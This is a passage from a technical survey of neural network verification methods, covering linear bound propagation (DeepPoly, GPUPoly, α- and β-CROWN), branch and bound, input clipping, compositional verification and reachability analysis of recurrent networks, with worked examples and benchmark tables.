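$$\lambda y\;\le\; h\;\le\;\frac{u\,(y-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

The upper line is the same as in the triangle relaxation, but a single lower line replaces the triangle's two lower sides, $h\ge0$ and $h\ge y$. Singh and colleagues explain that a sum of $p$ neurons with positive weights would have $2^p$ lower bounds if both sides were kept. DeepPoly chooses $\lambda=0$ if $u\le-l$ and $\lambda=1$ otherwise, which gives the smaller of the two possible areas between the lines. For a stable neuron the two lines coincide, so the relaxation is exact.

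To find an upper bound on some quantity, the verifier

1. writes it as a weighted sum of the neurons in the layer before;
2. replaces each neuron by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative;
3. inserts the weights and biases of the preceding affine layer and collects terms;
4. repeats this back-substitution until it reaches the input.

To compute a lower bound, the verifier swaps the roles of the lines. If the input set is a box with centre $x_0$ and radius $\epsilon$, the smallest value of the final expression $a^{\mathsf T}x+c$ is $a^{\mathsf T}x_0-\epsilon\sum_j|a_j|+c$. The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so the verifier must first bound the neurons of every earlier layer in the same way.

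Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly with the network used above for stars, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$, where $y_1=x_1+x_2$, $y_2=x_1-x_2$ and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Back-substitution gives $z\le2+x_1\le3$, the same bound as the triangle star. Adding the separate upper bounds of the two ReLUs would give 4, because the $x_2$ terms would not cancel.

They then add a second layer and two output scores, with ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, but back-substituting the first score minus the second gives [1, 4], because a neuron that feeds both scores cancels out. The first score is therefore always larger.

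### A bound that a star keeps

The missing lower line matters when a later neuron subtracts something. Suppose a skip connection carries $x_1$ forward and the next layer computes

$$q=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)-x_1 .$$

The triangle star finds the true minimum, 0, because it has both lower sides for each neuron. Adding the two flat sides gives $q\ge-x_1$, adding the two sloping sides gives $q\ge y_1+y_2-x_1=x_1$, and together they give $q\ge|x_1|\ge0$. DeepPoly has only one of these inequalities, so its lower bound is −1. Other combinations of slopes 0 and 1 also give −1. If outputs below −0.5 are unsafe, the star proves safety and DeepPoly returns "unknown".

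Max pooling causes a similar loss. Unless one pixel is always the largest, DeepPoly uses the pixel with the highest lower limit as the lower bound and a constant as the upper bound. In the earlier pooling example, DeepPoly gives [1, 8] for the pooled pixel minus $\alpha$, while the approximate ImageStar gave [4, 8].

### Convolutions on a graphics card

A verifier can back-substitute from all the neurons of a layer at once by putting their coefficients in a matrix, with one row per neuron. Each step then multiplies this matrix by the weights of an earlier layer. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a graphics-card version of DeepPoly based on this idea.

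For a convolution, most of the matrix would be zeros. GPUPoly stores coefficients only for a neuron's dependence set, the block of earlier neurons that can influence it. If this block is $W$ neurons wide, its width one layer further back is

$$W'=(W-1)\,s+f,$$

where $f$ is the width of the filter and $s$ is the number of pixels it moves at a time. Starting from a single neuron, a 3 × 3 filter gives a width of 3, and a 2 × 2 filter in the layer before gives 4. The substitution itself is a transposed convolution, the operation that segmentation networks use to enlarge images, so the filter never has to become a full matrix.

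In the first layer of VGG16, each neuron depends on at most 27 input values, so this removes nearly all of the full matrix. In the second layer, each neuron depends on up to 576 neurons of the first, so the whole layer has 1.8 billion coefficients, which take about 15 GB in double precision. GPUPoly processes such a matrix in pieces. It also drops a neuron's row once the bounds fix the neuron's sign, because its ReLU is then handled exactly and further substitution cannot improve on that.

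GPUPoly stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds outward, so its proofs also cover floating-point rounding. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the arithmetic. On a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons, it still took a median of only 4.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 309 seconds for DeepPoly on a CPU. Both verified 138 of 232 images at a radius of 8/255. The running times of NNV's DeepPoly in the ImageStar experiments therefore do not show how fast the method can be.

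The largest network in the study, with 34 layers and nearly a million neurons, took about 34.5 milliseconds. This network and the 230,000-neuron network were trained with methods designed to make robustness easy to prove. An ordinarily trained MNIST network with only 88,000 neurons took 266 milliseconds. A likely reason is that ordinary training leaves more neurons unstable, so GPUPoly can drop fewer rows.

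### Optimised slopes

Any lower slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best one depends on the quantity being bounded. Fast-Lin required the two lines to be parallel. Its successor, CROWN, let the slopes vary, and Zhang and colleagues report that dropping the requirement raised certified radii by up to 26%. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) then tuned every slope by gradient ascent. This method is now known as α-CROWN, where $\alpha$ stands for the lower slopes, not the predicate variables of a star.

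For the quantity $q$ above, slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ give

$$q\ge(\alpha_1+\alpha_2-1)\,x_1+(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,x_2\ge-|\alpha_1+\alpha_2-1|-|\alpha_1-\alpha_2| .$$

With both slopes at 0 the bound is −1, at 0.25 it is −0.5, and at 0.5 it is 0, which is exact. The verifier can stop the optimisation at any point and still have a sound bound.

If the ranges of the earlier neurons are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as an LP over the triangle relaxation. Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN can get a tighter bound than such an LP by also tuning the slopes used to compute those ranges. This is an advantage over verifiers that first compute the ranges with a quick method. A triangle star that solves LPs for all its unstable neurons already has the tightest ranges the relaxation allows, so on a ReLU network α-CROWN can match its bounds but not improve on them. α-CROWN is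 faster, though, because its gradient steps run in parallel on a graphics card.

### Branch and bound

No choice of slopes can prove that $z$ stays below 2.5, because the triangle relaxation itself allows 3. Branch and bound splits the problem until the bounds are good enough. Here it takes three subproblems:

- If $y_1<0$, the first ReLU is 0 and $z\le1+\tfrac12y_2\le2$.
- If $y_1\ge0$, then $z\le y_1+1+\tfrac12y_2=1+\tfrac32x_1+\tfrac12x_2\le3$, which is still too loose, so the verifier splits the second neuron as well.
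- If $y_1\ge0$ and $y_2\ge0$, then $z=2x_1\le2$.
- If $y_1\ge0$ and $y_2<0$, then $z=x_1+x_2\le2$.

The exact star method needs four sets for the same network. The verifier needs fewer cases because it leaves the second neuron relaxed in the first case, and the difference grows with the number of neurons it never has to split. The order of splitting matters, so verifiers estimate which neuron would improve the bound most. For networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, they often split the input box instead. Xu and colleagues note that splitting the input box does not scale to images.

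Plain bound propagation uses a split only to replace the ReLU by a straight line. It still minimises over the whole box, including inputs that violate the split. When both neurons are inactive, for example, $q=-x_1$, and its minimum over the box is −1, attained at $x_1=1$, although $x_1$ cannot be positive in this subproblem.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add each split to the bound with a multiplier $\beta\ge0$. Since $y_1$ and $y_2$ are negative in this subproblem, adding multiples of them can only lower the expression:

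$$q\ge-x_1+\beta_1(x_1+x_2)+\beta_2(x_1-x_2).$$

When both multipliers are 0.5, the right-hand side is 0, which is again the exact minimum. As with the slopes, gradient ascent finds good multipliers, and any non-negative values give a sound bound. Wang and colleagues prove that, with fixed ranges and the best slopes and multipliers, the bound equals that of an LP that includes the splits.

The multipliers also make the method complete. Some combinations of splits are impossible, such as $x_1+x_2\ge0$ for one neuron and $x_1+x_2+1<0$ for another. Plain bound propagation may return a negative bound for this empty subproblem even when no neurons are left to split. Xu and colleagues had to call an LP solver to detect such cases. With a multiplier $\beta$ on each split, the added terms are

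$$\beta(x_1+x_2+1)-\beta(x_1+x_2)=\beta,$$

which the verifier can make as large as it likes, and an unlimited lower bound shows that the subproblem is empty.

Wang and colleagues tested the combination on three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. These are the results for the smallest network, with the other tools' figures taken from their own publications:

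| Verifier | Mean seconds | Timeouts | Mean number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPs with a standard splitting rule (BaBSR) | 2,368 | 36% | 1,021 |
| Xu and colleagues | 695 | 17% | 119,523 |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 | 6% | 509,609 |
| β-CROWN, newer splitting rule (FSB) | 118 | 3% | 208,018 |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN explored about 500 times as many branches as the LP-based verifier in a tenth of the time. On an MNIST network with a perturbation radius of 0.3, bound propagation alone proved 1% of 200 images robust, while branch and bound with β-CROWN proved 70.5%. Attacks showed that at most 76.5% could be robust. Branch and bound can therefore make up for much of the looseness of the bounds, provided that each bound is fast enough to compute many thousands of times.

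### How the method differs from ImageStars

| | ImageStars | Linear bound propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | a centre image, one image per generator, and the constraints | two lines and a range per neuron |
| Recomputed | LPs for the ranges at each new layer | a pass back through all earlier layers for each new layer |
| More perturbed pixels | one more generator for each free value | same size of computation per pass, but looser bounds |
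| Counterexamples | all of them, in exact analysis | normally one |

An ImageStar passes through each layer once, whereas the number of backward steps in linear bound propagation grows with the square of the depth. But the backward method's coefficients need no more memory when every pixel can change than when only a few can. At the widest layer of VGG16, an expression for one score difference takes up 26 MB, while an ImageStar would need 3.9 TB for its generators. The backward method must still bound the intermediate neurons, but it can do so in batches and discard the coefficients afterwards.

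This advantage disappears when few pixels change. In StarV's VGG16 test with 200 attacked pixels, β-CROWN took about 40 times as long as StarV, although it ran on a converted network. Fixing most of the image makes the generators sparse, but a backward expression can still have millions of coefficients in the middle of the network.

Branch and bound stops at the first violation, so the complete set from exact star analysis is more useful for repairing the network. The two approaches also appear together in nnenum, which, according to Kaulen and colleagues, now has preliminary support for DeepPoly-style bounds alongside its stars and zonotopes.

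### Cutting planes and clipping

α,β-CROWN, the tool that grew out of this work, has since added cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that link several neurons and exclude combinations that only the relaxation allows. It also splits neurons with curved activation functions. For speed, however, it normally computed the ranges of intermediate neurons once at the start and kept them in every subproblem, even after splits had made much of the input box irrelevant.

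*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) tightens these ranges using inequalities that bound propagation has already produced. Some come from the splits, each of which implies a linear condition on the input. Others come from failed proofs. If the verifier has found that the output is at least $a^{\mathsf T}x+c$, and positive outputs are safe, only inputs with $a^{\mathsf T}x+c\le0$ still need checking. This region contains every violation but may also contain safe inputs.

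Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to fit the inequalities, as nnenum does with its zonotopes. The verifier then recalculates each neuron's range from its stored linear bounds. On one network this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a new round of bound propagation.

Complete clipping applies the condition directly to each neuron's linear bound. Take the condition $x_1+x_2\ge1$ from the nnenum example, which clips both inputs to between 0 and 1. For a neuron with input $x_1+x_2$, the original box gives a lower bound of −2 and the clipped box gives 0. Complete clipping uses a multiplier again and maximises

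$$\beta-2\,|1-\beta| ,$$

which gives the exact value 1 at $\beta=1$. Such a function has corners only where a coefficient becomes zero, so for a single inequality the algorithm can sort the corners and pick the best. With several inequalities it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial LP solver Gurobi at similar accuracy.

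The table shows the effect on three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits the input box: controllers with a stability guarantee (lsnc), ACAS Xu, and networks that replace parts of computer systems (nn4sys).

| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Subproblems, complete clipping | Seconds, no clipping | Seconds, relaxed clipping | Seconds, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 99 | 84 |
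| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 151 | 169 |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 1,194 | 2,846 |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, it nearly doubled the running time. Clipping made it possible to prove one more ACAS Xu property, but no additional properties on the other two benchmarks.

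The gains on image classifiers are modest too. On the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, clipping raised the number of properties proved from 121 to 131 when combined with the strongest cutting-plane method, and on TinyImageNet from 138 to 144. At most 168 of the CIFAR-100 properties and 157 of the TinyImageNet properties can hold, so 37 and 13 remain undecided.

### Cutting a network into parts

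Clipping reduces the number of subproblems, but the verifier still has to fit the network and its bounds into memory. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, address this with CoVeNN, which divides the network into consecutive parts and gives each to an existing verifier as a smaller problem. The method is called assume-guarantee reasoning. For a network $f=f_2\circ f_1$ with input set $X$, the verifier chooses a set $A$ of intermediate values and proves two statements:

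$$f_1(X)\subseteq A\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(A)\cap U=\emptyset .$$

The first guarantees that the intermediate values stay in $A$, and the second shows that the output is safe if they do. Together they prove the property for the whole network.

The difficulty is choosing $A$. If the small example network is cut after its ReLUs and we record only that each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, the bounds allow $z$ to reach 4. Adding the condition that the outputs sum to at most 3 recovers the bound for the uncut network. CoVeNN refines its assumptions step by step so that they stay accurate enough for the later parts. On seven networks with 140 properties in total, it proved nearly seven times as many properties as leading verifiers did on their own. The benefit should be greatest for networks that exhaust a verifier's memory, since on smaller ones the cut saves little and can loosen the bounds.

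## Following a recurrent network step by step

A recurrent network applies the same layer at every time step, unlike a convolutional network, which processes an image once. Each step can split the sets and loosen the bounds further. A verifier can unroll the steps into one large feedforward network, or it can carry a set of hidden states from one step to the next.

### Unrolling and integer programs

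Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, took the first approach with a tool called RNSVerify. Copy $t$ of the recurrent layer in the unrolled network needs the input $x_t$, but a feedforward network receives all its inputs at the start, so it has to pass the later inputs forward unchanged until they are used.

The tool offers two ways to do this. With "input on start", the first layer multiplies every input by the input weights, and the network carries each product forward to the step that uses it. With "input on demand", the network carries the raw inputs forward, and each layer multiplies only the one it needs. The carried values pass between layers with a weight of 1 and must bypass any ReLU, which would set negative values to zero. For a network with 2 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 steps, the first layer holds 128 values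 with input on start and 30 with input on demand.

RNSVerify then translates the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard encoding of $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$, with $y$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$, uses one variable $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge y,\qquad h\le u\,\delta,\qquad h\le y-l\,(1-\delta).$$

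If $\delta=1$, the constraints force $h=y$, and if $\delta=0$, they force $h=0$. Allowing $\delta$ to take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly the triangle relaxation. The solver starts from such relaxations and branches on the $\delta$ variables, so the method is another form of branch and bound. It is sound and complete for a fixed number of steps.

Akintunde and colleagues tested it on a network with 16 hidden units that had learned to balance a pendulum by pushing it left or right. The pendulum starts at most $\pi/64$ (about 3 degrees) to the right of vertical, and the property is that after $n$ steps it is no more than $\varepsilon$ to the left of vertical. The tool found a violation for $n=3$ and $\varepsilon=\pi/70$. When the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the network pushes it left at every step, and it ends at an angle of −0.046 radians, just past the limit of −0.045. The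 table gives the results for $\varepsilon=\pi/10$.

| Steps | Variables, input on start | Variables, input on demand | Seconds, input on start | Seconds, input on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 74 | 14 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693 | 0.7 |

Input on demand was faster on every problem with four or more steps. It took only 0.7 seconds at eight steps, probably because the pendulum can have fallen past the limit by then and the solver needs to find only one violating run. The number of variables grows faster than the number of steps because the program contains a separate unrolled network for the action at each step, and each of these networks is longer than the last.

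### Carrying a star forward in time

In their 2023 study of speaker recognition, Tran and colleagues keep only the current set of hidden states. Let $X_t$ be the input set at step $t$ and $H_{t-1}$ the set of hidden states from the step before. The next set is

$$H_t=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((W_{hh}H_{t-1}+b)\oplus W_{hx}X_t\big),$$

where $\oplus$ is the Minkowski sum. If $H_{t-1}$ has generators $V$ and $X_t$ has generators $V^x$, the star that enters the ReLU has generators $[\,W_{hh}V\;\;W_{hx}V^x\,]$. The exact method then splits this star at every unstable neuron, and the approximate one adds triangles. A separate affine map and the remaining layers produce the output set for that step.

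In the speaker example, each step adds 40 predicate variables and 80 constraints. After 20 steps, a star has 800 variables and at least 1,600 constraints. Storing it is easy because a generator has only one entry per memory unit, but the linear programs become slower to solve because they include the variables from every earlier step.

Tran and colleagues describe this as verification without unrolling. The method avoids building a large feedforward network that holds later inputs until they are needed, but it must still process every step and store every input, so its work grows with the length of the sequence.

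### An example over two steps

Take a recurrent layer with two memory units,

$$h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-h_{t-1}),\qquad k_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1}),$$

and the output $h_t+k_t$. Both units start at zero, and every input $x_t$ lies between −1 and 1.

After the first step, $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $k_1=0$. Exact analysis splits the input set at $x_1=0$ and gets two stars, one with $h_1=x_1$ and one with $h_1=0$.

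At the second step the Minkowski sum adds a variable for $x_2$. The unit $k_2$ equals $h_1$, since $h_1$ is never negative. The input to the other unit, $x_2-h_1$, can have either sign in both stars, so each splits again:

| First input | Second input | $h_2$ | $k_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1\ge0$ | $x_2\ge x_1$ | $x_2-x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $x_1\ge0$ | $x_2\le x_1$ | 0 | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
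| $x_1\le0$ | $x_2\ge0$ | $x_2$ | 0 | $x_2$ |
| $x_1\le0$ | $x_2\le0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest possible output is therefore 1.

The approximate method keeps one star. Its range for $h_1$ is 0 to 1, so $x_2-h_1$ lies between −2 and 1, and the upper side of the triangle is $h_2\le(x_2-h_1+2)/3$. Adding $k_2=h_1$ gives

$$h_2+k_2\;\le\;\tfrac23h_1+\tfrac13x_2+\tfrac23\;\le\;\tfrac53 .$$

This bound is reached at $x_1=x_2=1$, where the true value of $h_2$ is 0 but the triangle relaxation allows $2/3$. Interval analysis bounds $h_2$ and $k_2$ separately by 1, which gives an output bound of 2. If outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe, only the exact method proves the network safe.

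The three bounds stay at 1, 5/3 and 2 at every later step because $h_t$ never leaves the interval from 0 to 1. Over-approximation error therefore need not accumulate in a recurrent network. But the number of exact stars doubles at each step and passes one million at step 20, even though the bound they give is always 1.

### When the Minkowski sum is exact

The Minkowski sum is exact here if the disturbance at each step is independent of earlier ones. The hidden state depends only on earlier inputs, so any of its values can then occur with any value of $x_t$.

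If a faulty sensor adds the same error at every step, then $x_2=x_1$ in the example. When $x_1$ is positive, $h_1=x_1$ and $x_2-h_1=0$. When $x_1$ is negative, $h_1=0$ and $x_2-h_1$ is negative. In both cases $h_2=0$, but the Minkowski sum treats $x_2$ and $h_1$ as independent and still allows $h_2$ to reach 1. A verifier can avoid this overestimate by using the same predicate variable for both inputs and adding their generators instead of placing them side by side.

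A second recurrent layer creates such a link even if the inputs are independent. At step $t$ it receives the new state of the first layer and its own previous state, and both depend on $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$. Treating the two states as independent loses precision and duplicates variables. With 40 inputs per step, the second layer's star would have 8,400 variables after 20 steps instead of 800, not counting those from triangles.

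### Worst-case and measured growth

For a layer with $n$ memory units and $p$ ReLU outputs, Tran and colleagues prove that the exact output set at step $T$ consists of at most

$$2^{Tn+p}$$

stars. Each step can split every star up to $n$ times, and the output layer can split it another $p$ times. Even two memory units and 20 outputs would allow $2^{60}$ stars after 20 steps, or about $10^{18}$.

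They measured the actual numbers on a small speaker-recognition network with one recurrent layer, using the 25 constant test sequences and the radius of 0.01 described earlier. Five of the inputs give an idea of the range:

| Input | Stars, 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | Seconds, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 22 |
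| 21 | 2 | 26 | 288 | 3,194 | 162 |
| 24 | 3 | 34 | 377 | 4,181 | 378 |

Ten of the 25 inputs still had a single star after 20 steps, so no neuron changed sign anywhere in the set. The counts for input 24 are Fibonacci numbers, five places apart in the sequence. They grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step, as they would if a single neuron could be active at any step but never at two steps in a row. This growth is far slower than the worst case but still exponential, and at the same rate input 24 would have more than 500,000 stars after 30 steps.

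At 20 steps, the exact method took about 25 seconds per input on average, which Tran and colleagues report is about ten times faster than RNSVerify. That factor is a poor guide to the speedup on a typical input, because five of the 25 inputs accounted for 99% of the star method's time and the median was only 0.18 seconds.

The exact analysis found that 13 of the 25 inputs were robust at 20 steps and 12 were not, although a tool based on invariants had reported all 25 as robust. The number of non-robust inputs was 4 at 5 steps, 9 at 10, 6 at 15 and 12 at 20. This number can fall as the sequence gets longer because the property concerns only the speaker chosen at the last step. An early disturbance may change the answer for a while and then lose its effect.

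### All the sequences that cause a violation

As in a feedforward network, exact star analysis can recover every violation, because an output star at step $t$ still uses the variables of the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_t$. Where an output star intersects the unsafe set, the algorithm keeps the combined constraints but replaces the centre and generators with those of the original input sets. This gives a star of inputs for each time step. These stars share the same variables, so the verifier constructs a counterexample by choosing one value for each variable and computing the inputs for all steps from those values. Choosing the inputs for each step independently could produce a sequence that causes no violation.

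In the two-step example, suppose outputs of 0.8 or more are unsafe. Three of the four stars reach this region, and the sequences that lead there are exactly those with $x_1\ge0.8$ or $x_2\ge0.8$. For the speaker network at 20 steps, all 4,181 stars for input 24 contained counterexamples, compared with 8 of the 40 stars for input 1. These shares are not probabilities, because the stars differ in size.

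### One star over twenty steps

Tran and colleagues tested the approximate method on six larger networks. These have one or two recurrent layers with 2 to 8 memory units each, followed by five layers of 32 ReLU neurons and an output layer with 20 speakers. The table shows how many of the same 25 inputs the method proved robust. The percentages are relaxation factors, so at 0% the method solves all the linear programs. (The printed pseudocode has the percentage the other way round, but the running times agree with the text.)

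| Memory units per layer | Proved, 5 steps, 0% | Proved, 20 steps, 0% | Seconds, 20 steps, 0% | Proved, 20 steps, 100% | Seconds, 20 steps, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 23 | 0.08 | 23 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 24 | 25 | 0.13 | 24 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 22 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 0.07 |
| 2 and 2 | 23 | 9 | 92 | 6 | 0.28 |
| 4 and 2 | 22 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 0.33 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 21 | 509 | 12 | 0.43 |

The one-layer network with four memory units and the two-layer network with two per layer have the same number of memory units. At 20 steps, the method proved 25 cases for the one-layer network and 9 for the two-layer network, and took about 700 times as long on the two-layer network. The extra variables and lost links described above could explain both differences if the tool handles the second layer with the same Minkowski sum. But the networks were trained separately, so some of the difference may come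 from their weights.

Partial relaxation sometimes made the analysis slower as well as weaker. On the network with two layers of four units, a relaxation factor of 50% at 15 steps reduced the number of proofs from 25 to 17 and increased the average time from 70 to 114 seconds. This is probably because looser ranges make more neurons look unstable at later steps, and each of these neurons adds a variable to every later linear program.

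StarV, the later Python tool, can limit this growth by removing predicate variables according to their depth in the network. In a test on two-step LSTM and GRU networks, Tran and colleagues proved the fewest cases when they combined the strongest reduction with estimated ranges.

### Splitting only a few neurons

Splitting only the neurons that matter most is a compromise between using one star and using thousands. In the two-step example, a single split is enough to show that the output is at most 1. The output is $x_2$ if $x_2-h_1\ge0$ and $h_1$ otherwise, and both are at most 1.

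Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, apply this idea to linear bound propagation. Their method first bounds the scores by substituting backwards through all the time steps. If this fails, it

1. estimates from gradients how much each unstable neuron at each step contributes to the score of the correct class;
2. keeps the five with the largest contributions and sorts them by time;
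3. splits the first one at zero and recomputes the bounds for all later steps in both cases;
4. continues with the next neuron wherever the proof still fails.

They split early neurons first because an early error passes through every later step. This order is not always best. In the example, splitting $h_1$ first leaves the bound for positive $x_1$ at 5/3, and only the later split lowers it to 1.

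Lin and Hong tested networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on 50 CIFAR-10 images, cut into sequences of 8 to 32 steps. They increased the radius in steps of 0.001 until plain bound propagation failed, then checked whether splitting could prove that same radius. The results for ReLU networks were:

| Steps | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
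| 12 | 16 of 47 | 20 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| 24 | 16 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| 32 | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The second number in each cell counts the images for which plain bound propagation failed at some radius up to 0.1. On pen strokes from MNIST digits, with 45 steps, splitting helped in only 3 to 11 of 50 cases. Splitting helps less often on longer sequences because the five split neurons are a smaller share of those that cause error. Each success may also be small, since a proof at the next radius extends the certified range by only 0.001.

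These networks are much wider than those in the star experiments, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Lin and Hong limit the Euclidean length of the disturbance at each step, while Tran and colleagues let every input value change by the full radius.

### Sequences of varying length

All these methods fix the number of steps in advance, but spoken commands and sensor recordings vary in length. Checking only the longest length can miss failures at shorter ones. In the speaker experiment with exact analysis, input 14 was robust at 5 and 15 steps but not at 10 or 20.

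NNV 3.0 lets the user specify a shortest and a longest length, $T_{\min}$ and $T_{\max}$. According to VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary*, it then computes the union of the reachable sets for all lengths in between:

$$O=O_{T_{\min}}\cup O_{T_{\min}+1}\cup\dots\cup O_{T_{\max}} .$$

The property holds if no set in the union intersects the unsafe set. In a recurrent network that reads its input in one direction, the hidden states at step 10 are used to compute those at step 11. A verifier can therefore compute the states up to $T_{\max}$ once and pass each relevant set through the output layers.

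For classification, the verifier also has to choose the right unsafe set for each sequence length. The network may assign the unchanged sequence to one class after 10 steps and another after 15, so a different class at a different length is not necessarily an error caused by the disturbance. In the example code of VeriVITAL's *Recurrent Neural Networks*, the tool runs the network on the unchanged sequence separately for 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps and checks each output set against the class for that length.

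An earlier NNV study, *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023), represents a whole time series as one star, with a row for each measured feature and a column for each time step. In its example, a series of four features over four steps has a disturbance of up to 2 in either direction on the first feature at the second step, which needs only one generator. A single generator that is nonzero in several columns can also describe a sensor fault that lasts for several steps.

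### Recurrent networks in closed loops

In a control system, the network's output affects its next input. For example, a controller moves a cart and then reads the cart's new position. The next input and the hidden state both depend on the same earlier steps, so a Minkowski sum would combine states and inputs that cannot occur together.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep track of these links with hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope is a set of the form

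$$\{\,c+G^c\xi^c+G^b\xi^b \;:\; A^c\xi^c+A^b\xi^b=d\,\},$$

in which each entry of $\xi^c$ can take any value from −1 to 1, but each entry of $\xi^b$ must be either −1 or 1. The columns of $G^c$ are the continuous generators and those of $G^b$ the binary ones. For instance, the numbers $\xi^c+3\xi^b$ form two separate intervals, from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4. With $q$ binary generators, one hybrid zonotope can represent up to $2^q$ convex pieces, for which the exact star method would need separate stars.

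Zhang and Xu combine the set of old hidden states with the set of current inputs using an operation they call the constrained product. Both sets come from the same initial set, so they share its variables and constraints. The constrained product stacks the two vectors but keeps only one copy of the shared variables, so every pair in the result comes from the same initial state. In the faulty-sensor example, where $x_2=x_1$, this would give the exact answer, $h_2=0$.

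Each unstable ReLU adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equality constraints, so the description of the set grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs. The exact star method, by comparison, can double its number of sets at each one. However, the verifier must solve a mixed-integer program to check whether a hybrid zonotope meets the unsafe set, as RNSVerify does, and in the worst case the solver must still examine exponentially many combinations of binary values.

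### Forwards and backwards

For each time $t$, Zhang and Xu compute a set of pairs $(x_1,x_t)$, where $x_1$ is an initial state of the system and $x_t$ is the state it reaches at time $t$. The same set can answer two questions:

- Restricting $x_1$ to a given initial set and reading off $x_t$ gives the forward reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach.
- Restricting $x_t$ to a target set and reading off $x_1$ gives the backward reachable set, which contains every initial state that leads to the target.

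A system with the single transition $x_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $x_1 \in [-1, 1]$ shows the difference between forward and backward analysis. Forward analysis maps the initial states $[-1, 0.5]$ to $[0, 0.5]$. Backward analysis maps the target interval $[0.5, 1]$ to the initial states $[0.5, 1]$, but it maps the single target 0 to all initial states in $[-1, 0]$.

Forward analysis is usually better for a proof because it can start from the initial set alone. Backward analysis normally has to cover the whole range of possible states, where more neurons are unstable. If a proof fails, the backward set shows which initial states caused the failure.

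When the exact set becomes too complex, the user can limit the number of binary generators. The method ranks the unstable ReLUs across all layers and time steps by the area of their triangle relaxations. It represents the ReLUs with the largest areas exactly and uses the relaxation for the rest. Raising the limit never enlarges the computed set, and the set is exact once the limit reaches the number of unstable ReLUs.

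Zhang and Xu demonstrated this on two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 memory units models the carts, and another with 8 models the controller. The initial set is a box of positions and speeds. The numbers of unstable ReLUs up to times 2, 3, 4 and 5 were 3, 5, 6 and 9. At time 5 the two versions of the set had these sizes:

| Version | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equality constraints |
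|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 40 | 9 | 27 |
| At most two exact ReLUs | 47 | 2 | 27 |

Relaxing a ReLU turns its binary generator into a continuous one, so the relaxed version has more continuous generators. It allows at most 4 combinations of binary values instead of 512, but its sets are visibly larger.

Zhang and Xu give no running times, so the experiment does not show whether the method is faster than exact stars. The test is also small, with 12 memory units and four transitions. The proof applies to the network that models the carts, and it applies to real carts only if someone also bounds the modelling error. RNSVerify's pendulum result has the same limitation, since a ReLU network approximates the pendulum's motion.

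The demonstration also computes the initial states that reach a chosen unsafe region at time 5, and from them the possible states at each intermediate time. Zhang and Xu then build a set of unsafe sequences by allowing any combination of states from these sets. The result contains every unsafe run, but also sequences that no run follows. Keeping the shared variables, as Tran and colleagues do for counterexamples, would exclude the extra sequences.

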